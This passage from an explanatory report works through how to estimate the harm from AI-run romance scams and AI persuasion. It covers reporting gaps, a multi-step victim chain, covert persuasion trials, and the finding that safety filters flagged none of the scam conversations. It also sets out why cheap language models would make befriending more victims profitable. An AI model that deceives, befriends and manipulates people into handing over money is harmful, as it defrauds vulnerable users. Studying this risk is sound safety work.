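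Estimates of unreported losses vary widely. *The Scam Economy* (2026), by the advocacy group Consumer Federation of America, puts the true cost of online scams and crimes in 2024 at $119 billion or more, about seven times the $16.6 billion reported to the FBI. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) estimated that fraud could have cost consumers as much as $195.9 billion that year, according to The Spokesman-Review's *Americans lost a record $15.9 billion to scams in 2025, FTC says*.

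People aged 60 and over reported losing $2.4 billion to scams in 2024, but the FTC estimates that they actually lost between $10.1 billion and $81.5 billion, depending on the method used, according to ConsumerAffairs' *Older Americans lost $2.4 billion to scams in 2024, FTC says*. That is 4 to 34 times the reported losses. Applying those multipliers to the $929 million for romance fraud would give about $4 billion to $32 billion. Even that range may be wrong, because victims of romance fraud may be more ashamed than other victims and less likely to report it.

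### What 50 reports could mean

Reports of harm from chatbots have the same problem, and it is also unclear which users to count. Suppose an evaluator finds 50 credible reports from one year in which someone lost a large sum after an AI companion encouraged them to spend it. To turn the reports into a rate, the evaluator needs three more numbers: how many people were at risk (*N*), what share of cases led to a report (*r*), and in what share of cases the person would have kept the money without the AI's influence (*c*). The yearly rate of harm due to the AI is then:

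rate = (50 ÷ *r*) × *c* ÷ *N*

| | Low estimate | Middle estimate | High estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| People at risk (*N*) | 50 million who tried a companion | 5 million who use one every week | 500,000 who have used one daily for six months |
| Share of cases reported (*r*) | 1 in 2 | 1 in 20 | 1 in 200 |
| Total cases (50 ÷ *r*) | 100 | 1,000 | 10,000 |
| Share due to the AI (*c*) | 20% | 50% | 80% |
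| Cases due to the AI | 20 | 500 | 8,000 |
| Yearly rate | 1 in 2.5 million | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 63 |

The highest rate is 40,000 times the lowest, though both use the same 50 reports. The choice of users contributes a factor of 100, assumptions about reporting another 100, and assumptions about causation 4. Which users to count depends partly on the question. Someone deciding whether to try a companion app needs a different rate from someone who has confided in one every night for months. The high estimate also makes sense only if all 50 people were long-term daily users. Even after choosing one group, an evaluator would face a 400-fold range from the assumptions about reporting and causation.

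More reports wouldn't necessarily narrow the estimate, because news coverage itself prompts people to come forward. The Human Line Project, a support group for people whose lives a chatbot has upended, had gathered data from about 200 members by December 2025, according to The National's *AI users are reporting spirals into paranoia, delusion and psychosis* (2025), and had 300 members by the time of AFP's article. That growth could reflect more cases or greater awareness of the group. Small began looking for others after she saw news stories. Tom Millar, a Canadian who spent $10,000 on a telescope while ChatGPT was praising his theories of physics, read about a similar case just as he was starting to have doubts. People who never see such a story may blame themselves and tell nobody.

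Most of the group's members had used ChatGPT. That would be likely even if every chatbot were equally risky, because so many people use it.

The evaluator could compare two lists of cases to estimate the total, including cases on neither list. Ecologists estimate fish populations this way by marking and releasing one catch, then counting the marked fish in a second. Suppose 50 people appear in news reports, 60 belong to a support group, and 10 are on both lists. One in six group members was therefore in the news. If reporters also found one in six of all cases, the total is 50 × 6, or 300.

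This works only if being on one list makes a person no more likely to be on the other. But reporters often find people through support groups, as AFP did, which makes the overlap too large and the estimate too low. People who are too ashamed to talk to anyone would be missing from both lists.

A company could get better evidence by surveying a random sample of long-term users, asking whether their AI companion had ever encouraged a large purchase and whether they had gone ahead. The company would then know how many people were at risk, and far fewer cases would go unreported, though some people would still hide what they had done. The survey would not show how many would have spent the money anyway.

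### Why scammers don't need typical victims

People who lose money to romance-baiting have been selected in several stages. Suppose scammers message 100,000 people and 2,000 reply. The scammers keep the 200 who seem richest, loneliest and least suspicious, and befriend them for two months. Ten of the 200 pay $40,000 each.

We can't tell from these numbers how an ordinary adult would respond to two months of false friendship. The success rate among the people the workers befriended is 5%, but the workers chose them because they seemed likely to pay. The rate among everyone who got a message is 0.01%, but nearly all of those people ignored the message and were never befriended.

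The scammers have made $400,000, partly by choosing whom to befriend. They don't need to know how persuasive the relationships are. They care mainly about whether the people they choose bring in more money than it costs to befriend them.

This means AI could create many more victims without being any more persuasive than a human. Suppose it costs $500 in labour to befriend one person for two months. The workers dropped 1,800 people who replied, of whom 0.5%, or nine, would eventually have paid $20,000 each. Befriending all 1,800 would have cost $900,000 and brought in $180,000, so the scammers saved money by dropping them. If a language model could do the same work for $50 a person, it would cost $90,000 and the scammers would make a profit. The number of victims would rise from 10 to 19, and the nine new victims would be poorer and more sceptical than the first ten.

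An evaluator estimating the risk from scams therefore needs to know how cheaply an AI can find and befriend susceptible people, as well as how many of them will pay. When the risk is that a company steers all its users, the average effect matters more, and scam victims are a poor guide to it. Long-term users of AI companions fall somewhere between scam victims and average users, because no scammer selected them but they liked the relationship enough to stay.

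## Combining the evidence into a risk estimate

To estimate how many people an AI scammer would harm, an evaluator can break the scam into steps, estimate what share of people complete each one, and multiply those shares. Chen and colleagues used two steps for political persuasion: whether voters receive a message and whether they accept it. Simon reports their estimate that a chatbot would cost $48 to $75 per persuaded voter, compared with $100 for traditional campaigning. A befriending scam has more steps, and the evidence is weakest for the last one, where the victim pays.

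### A chain for the befriending scammer

Suppose a scammer has a language model text a million people, pretending to have the wrong number. Some reply, some of those keep talking for two months, some of those form a bond, and some of those send a large sum. Nobody has measured what fraction of people reach any of these steps with an AI scammer, so the evaluator has to borrow figures or guess.

Political campaigns that use AI to text voters offer a proxy for the reply rate. One group texted more than 1.1 million people in Wisconsin and told Wisconsin Public Radio that over 10,000 had responded, or about 0.9%. The campaign that Tadepalli cites got replies from 1.7%. In WNYC's *Some are raising ethical concerns about political text messages using AI*, a partner at a texting company puts the rate at 5% to 10%, but he also says that 2.5 million texts led to 20,000 to 30,000 conversations, which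 is about 1%. A range of about 1% to 10% covers all of these.

The same company says 10% to 20% of those who reply exchange ten or more texts. In Tadepalli's example, 10% to 20% stayed for an hour or more. An hour is much shorter than two months, so 20% is better treated as a maximum. The minimum of 2% is a guess.

The four-week trial by Kirk and colleagues gives a rough idea of how many people form a bond. In it, 44% of participants chose to say goodbye to the AI, but so did about 28% of people who had talked to it only once. The researchers also paid people to keep coming back, which a scammer wouldn't do. A range of 5% to 50% for the share who form a bond allows for these problems.

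The payment itself has no good proxy. In the trial by Gressel and colleagues, 46% of volunteers installed a free app for a new friend, but doing that is too different from sending the friend a large sum.

| Step | Low | Middle | High | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People texted | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 | The scammer's choice |
| Reply | 1% | 3% | 10% | Borrowed from political texting |
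| Keep talking for two months | 2% | 6% | 20% | Maximum borrowed from political texting, minimum guessed |
| Form a bond | 5% | 16% | 50% | Borrowed from a paid trial and widened by guesswork |
| Send a large sum | 0.1% | 1% | 10% | Guessed |
| Victims per million people texted | 0.01 | 3 | 1,000 | |

The highest result is 100,000 times the lowest, but an evaluator would have to be wrong in the same direction at every step to reach either extreme, which is unlikely if the errors are independent. The ranges for replying, continuing and bonding each span one power of ten, and the range for paying spans two. If the evaluator is 90% confident in each range, the combined 90% range spans about √(1² + 1² + 1² + 2²) = 2.6 powers of ten, or a factor of about 440. Centred on 3 victims per million people texted, it runs from about 0.15 to 65.

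The errors may not be independent. A more charming model might get more replies, keep more people talking and collect more money, so the true figure could be nearer an extreme than this calculation suggests. The rates could also rise along the chain, because people who spend two months texting a stranger are probably lonelier than the average participant in a paid trial.

The most useful number to study is the share of bonded people who would pay. If the evaluator knew it exactly, the combined range would shrink from 440-fold to about 54-fold. Knowing the exact reply rate would shrink it only to about 280-fold.

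Fraud statistics can be used to check the total. The FBI received 23,159 complaints about confidence and romance fraud in 2025. At the bottom of the range, 0.15 victims per million opening messages, scammers would have had to send about 150 billion messages to produce that many complaints, or more than one a day for every American. That rate therefore looks too low, at least if an AI does about as well as human scammers. The check is rough, because some of those victims met the scammer on a dating site and many other victims never complained.

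An evaluator should also check whether the chain omits a step at which someone might stop the scam. When Gressel and colleagues ran romance-baiting conversations through three widely used safety filters, they flagged none. Those filters are therefore no reason to lower the estimate, though a phone company might block the texts or a bank might stop the payment.

### Carrying a result over to a costlier request

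The payment rate matters most, but a trial result can't simply replace the guess. In the trial by Gressel and colleagues, 46% of volunteers installed an app for the AI and 18% did so for the human. If 0.1% of people, a figure chosen only for illustration, would send their savings to the human partner after a week of friendly texting, these installation rates alone would not determine how many would send them to the AI.

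One method carries over the difference between the two rates. The AI's lead was 28 percentage points, so the answer would be 28.1%.

Another method carries over the *odds ratio*. The odds of something are the chance that it happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. The odds of installing the app were 46 ÷ 54 = 0.85 with the AI and 18 ÷ 82 = 0.22 with the human, a ratio of 3.9. At a rate of 0.1%, the odds are about 0.001, and multiplying them by 3.9 gives a rate of about 0.4%.

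Among 100,000 people, 100 would pay the human, and either 390 or 28,100 would pay the AI. Using the lower AI payment rate (0.4%) in the chain above gives about 1 victim per million people texted, and using the higher rate (28%) gives about 80.

Carrying over the odds ratio is more defensible than carrying over the 28 points. Suppose people differ in how reluctant they are, and the AI gives everyone the same push. That push changes many decisions about installing a free app, because many people are already close to agreeing, but few decisions about sending savings to a new friend, because hardly anyone is close to doing that. Carrying over the 28 points assumes that as many people are close to giving away their savings as are close to installing an app.

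The 0.4% figure is only a starting point, because using an odds ratio assumes a particular distribution of reluctance across people. If reluctance is normally distributed instead, the same push gives a payment rate of about 1.1%. The trial is also too small to estimate the push precisely. If its results had come from two separate groups of 22, the 95% confidence interval for the odds ratio would run from about 0.95 to 15, which corresponds to payment rates of 0.1% to 1.5%.

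The effect might also differ for a larger request. In an invented example from the discussion of small stakes, 45% of people gave £1 when a familiar AI companion asked, compared with 40% when an unfamiliar AI did. For £20, the figures were 25% and 5%, so the odds ratio rose from 1.2 to 6.3. The effect could instead shrink if people do small favours for a friendly chatbot but become suspicious when it mentions money. Only a trial that asks for several different amounts could show which pattern is closer to the truth.

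The same choice arises with other results. *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) describes AI as nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising donations, a lead of about 15 pence per person. Neither figure predicts what would happen if the AI asked for £1,000.

### Adding up months of influence

Most trials measure one conversation, so an evaluator also needs a model of how repeated conversations add up. The simplest one assumes that every conversation adds the same amount, *d*, and that a fixed share of the total, *r*, survives each week. Just after the *n*th weekly conversation, the total effect is:

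total = *d* × (1 + *r* + *r*² + … + *r*ⁿ⁻¹) = *d* × (1 − *r*ⁿ) ÷ (1 − *r*)

The social media pilot by Velez and colleagues can supply both numbers. Its one-sided conversations moved opinions by 0.168 SD, and 0.101 SD remained three weeks later. If 60% of an effect survives three weeks, then *r*³ = 0.6 and *r* is about 0.84 a week. Eight weekly conversations would add up to 0.168 × 4.75, or about 0.8 SD. If the conversations continued indefinitely, the total would level off at about 1.07 SD, where each week's loss equals the new gain.

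The assumption about fading fits the pilot fairly well. It predicts that 0.036 SD would remain after nine weeks, and the researchers found 0.03 SD. *AI Weakens, But Does Not Strengthen, Political Attitudes* adds a little support, because conversations with an AI reduced people's confidence in their views for up to 21 days. But the AI did not strengthen views people already held, so what accumulates may depend on what the AI is trying to do.

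The total depends far more on whether repetition weakens the effect:

| Assumption | Effect after eight weeks |
|---|---|
| Eight equal doses, 60% of each surviving three weeks | 0.80 SD |
| The same, but with 57% surviving five weeks, as in an experiment on immigration | 0.94 SD |
| Eight doses, each half as effective as the one before | 0.12 SD |
| Full-strength doses, but only 1.2 per person over the eight weeks | 0.12 SD |
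| Result of the eight-week covert trial | 0.034 SD |

If each conversation is half as effective as the last, the total effect peaks at 0.23 SD in the third week and then falls, because new conversations add less than is lost as the effects of earlier ones fade. After eight weeks, the total is smaller than the effect of the first conversation alone.

The covert trial by Velez and colleagues found an effect far below 0.8 SD, and its weekly results stayed flat. The assumption that most clearly fails in this trial is that everyone gets a dose every week. On average, people had only 1.2 conversations in which the assistant argued its side. Spread evenly over the eight weeks, those doses would produce about 0.12 SD if each was as strong as the pilot's. The observed effect was less than a third of that, probably because a couple of sentences about a basic income are less persuasive than a whole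 conversation about social media.

The trial therefore provides little evidence on whether repetition weakens persuasion, since few participants experienced much of it. An AI companion that talks to someone every evening could easily deliver a dose a week, and then the weakening would matter a great deal. Some weakening is likely, because people learn little from an argument they have already heard many times, and someone who already half agrees has less room to change their mind. A companion could slow the weakening by finding new arguments.

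Effects may also fade faster in the first few days than they do in the model. In the covert trial, the effect was 0.099 SD among people whose last chance for the subject to come up was within a day of the final survey, 0.059 SD when it was within a week, and 0.034 SD overall. If this suggestive pattern is real, weekly doses would build up less than the formula predicts, but a companion that talked to someone every day could keep renewing the part of the effect that fades quickly.

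None of these totals can be used directly in the scam chain, because they measure opinions. A shift of 0.8 SD in someone's view of cryptocurrency doesn't show whether they would put their savings into it.

### Whether a bond adds anything

The chain assumes that people pay because of a bond. If a bond makes no difference, the evaluator should remove the bonding step and apply the 1% payment rate to everyone who kept talking, including those who never became attached. The middle estimate would then rise from 3 victims to 18.

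Few studies have compared people with and without a bond, or anything close to one:

- In the covert trial, the effect was 0.060 SD among people who trusted the assistant and 0.021 SD among those who didn't, a difference that could be due to chance.
- A manipulative farewell kept people in a chat equally well after 5 minutes of conversation and after 15.
- In the five-day trial of relationship advice, people grew more willing to take the chatbot's advice, but a memory of earlier sessions didn't lead them to accept more of its impossible suggestions.
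- People trusted an AI adviser more than a human one and donated the same amount.
- Warm models raised reliance on the AI by 2.7 points out of 100 compared with cold ones.

Kirk and colleagues found that the subject of conversation had a larger effect. People assigned to discuss emotional and personal topics scored 8.6 points higher on reliance than people assigned to debate policy, and the gap grew from 7.2 points in the first week to 10.1 in the fourth. Because the assignment was random, the conversations themselves caused the difference. But the reliance score partly measures whether people acted on the AI's advice, and someone discussing a quarrel with their sister gets more advice they can act on than someone debating a tax. The score may therefore rise without the AI being any more persuasive.

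Knowing a lot about someone, as most friends do, seems to add little to political persuasion. Argyle et al. (2025) found no evidence that tailoring a message to its reader, or letting people discuss it with the AI, was much more persuasive than a single generic message. Simon describes a similar result for personalisation in the study of more than 42,000 people. But these were brief exchanges about politics, and scammers use personal details for other purposes, such as choosing whom to befriend and when to ask for money.

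Taken together, these comparisons don't show that a bond makes people easier to persuade, but they don't rule it out either, because none paired a strong bond with a request that required sacrifice. An evaluator should use a range that includes no effect, and should not set the upper end by assuming that attachment to an AI works like attachment to a person.

### What simulated users can add

Some researchers replace the human participant with a second language model. It might play a lonely retiree while the first model tries to befriend and defraud it. Nobody gets hurt, and a team can run thousands of these conversations in a day.

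Simulations are most useful for showing what the AI will do. A team can check whether a model will play the scammer, how soon it asks for money, and whether it keeps its instructions secret. The team can also compare hundreds of scripts and choose a few to test on people. In an analysis they had not preregistered, Velez and colleagues ran each of their models through 60 simulated exchanges. DeepSeek argued its assigned side in 45 and Claude in 53.

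Even the AI can behave differently with real people than with simulated ones. In the covert trial, the assistant brought up basic income in only 11% of the conversations that offered an opening. The simulated exchanges probably gave it more obvious openings.

Simulations are less reliable at predicting how people will react to a message than how often they will hear it. Velez and colleagues replayed participants' earlier conversations and correctly identified who would hear the covert argument most, but those people were no more persuaded than other participants. Even this replay had an advantage over a fully simulated user, because it used real people's messages and simulated only the assistant.

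Political campaigns already rely on simulated people for such predictions. Axios' *GOP campaigns go all-in on AI* (2026) describes Republican campaigns using a platform called Aaru to poll imaginary voters and forecast how they would respond to advertisements. Users say it represents local voters well, but a proper test would compare the forecasts with the reactions of real voters who saw the same advertisements.

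An evaluator could test a user simulator by using it to predict a trial's result before the trial begins. If it correctly predicted how many people would give £1, £5 and £20 to an AI they had known for a month, its prediction for £50 would deserve some trust. But two simulators could match all the available results and still give different predictions for people who have confided in an AI for a year and are now asked for their savings. One might predict that 0.4% would pay and the other 28%, and there would be no human data to show which was right. Running more simulations would not settle the question, because an inaccurate simulator would repeat the same mistake across a million conversations.

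Simulated users can suggest which untested combinations look dangerous, but an estimate of their risk based only on simulation should be treated as a guess when combined with the other evidence.

### Whether laboratory effects carry over to the world

Researchers and commentators disagree about how much weight to give the laboratory results. Tadepalli argues that they don't translate into real-world persuasion, citing the 2026 midterms and the covert influence operations that OpenAI has described since 2024. In the company's first report, none of the five operations scored above 2 on a six-point scale of how far such campaigns spread, and many operators had ChatGPT write replies to their own posts because nobody else was replying. According to Tadepalli, persuasion is easier in experiments because the participants have agreed to pay attention.

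In *Why I worry about superhuman AI persuasion* (2026), Linch, writing for the research organisation Forethought, reaches a milder version of the same view. Linch's best guess is that AI's real-world persuasive ability is somewhere between that of a typical person and that of a typical professional, such as a salesperson. The charity experiment doesn't change this estimate much, because the canvassers were asking for fractions of a pound. As further evidence, Linch notes that industries built on persuasion have taken up language models no faster than other office work. If the models were already as good as professionals at many of the tasks, those industries should be adopting them as quickly as software companies have.

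One reply to the doubters is that averages can hide rare but large harms. Kirk and colleagues note that their trial covered the general population, and that reports of mental health crises suggest a path to serious harm for vulnerable users. In the scam chain, three victims per million people texted lose $40,000 each. The scammer gets $120,000, but the average loss is 12 cents per person texted, which no survey of average spending would detect.

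Another reply is that the studies don't cover relationships. Tadepalli discusses only political and social media persuasion. Linch intends the real-world estimate to include sustained relationships, but bases it on an overall impression because there is little to measure. On the other side, the UK AI Security Institute's *What have we learnt about how AI systems can influence people?* (2026) lists real cases, such as extremist groups using AI to expand their recruitment, but says that they illustrate the risk without showing how effective the influence is.

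Both sides are partly right because they are talking about different steps. Tadepalli has strong evidence on whether people reply and keep talking, which is a good reason to use low rates for those steps. But a scammer can accept a 1% reply rate as long as texts are cheap, whereas a campaign needs to move a large share of the voters. We also can't tell from election results whether someone would send money to a companion they had known for months. But the lack of a test isn't evidence of danger, and anyone who believes that relationships make AI much more persuasive still has to explain why the few comparisons so far have found so little.

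The disagreement is also partly about timing. Linch doubts that today's systems are very persuasive outside the laboratory but thinks they could soon exceed the best human persuaders, and considers this among the most important AI risks. An evaluator should therefore give the date of the estimate and name the models it is based on. Gressel and colleagues used Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4o, which are now well behind the leading models.

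### Wording the conclusion

An evaluator who has built this chain must describe it without making the guesses sound like findings. A weak conclusion could be worded like this:

We roughly estimate that a language model that befriends people by text for two months might persuade 3 of every million people it texts to send large sums, with a plausible range of 0.15 to 65. The share of people who would pay is a guess, and it adds more uncertainty than any other step. We do not know whether an emotional bond would increase that share.

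A moderate conclusion needs a narrower claim with direct evidence behind it:

Language models can keep up a friendly text conversation for a week while passing as human, and can persuade some people to install an app or donate small amounts. If automation makes it cheaper to befriend people, scammers will probably be able to target more of them, even if the models are no more persuasive than human scammers.

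The first sentence of that conclusion describes what happened in trials. The second assumes only that scammers will keep responding to costs as they do now, and doesn't require a high payment rate.

This conclusion would be unjustified:

> AI is two and a half times as persuasive as a human scammer, and nearly half of the people it befriends will do what it asks.

That conclusion extrapolates from 22 volunteers and a free app to victims and their savings, and it relies on university staff with six hours of training as stand-ins for scammers. It would be equally unjustified to conclude that AI companions pose little risk because eight weeks of covert persuasion by an ordinary assistant barely changed opinions.
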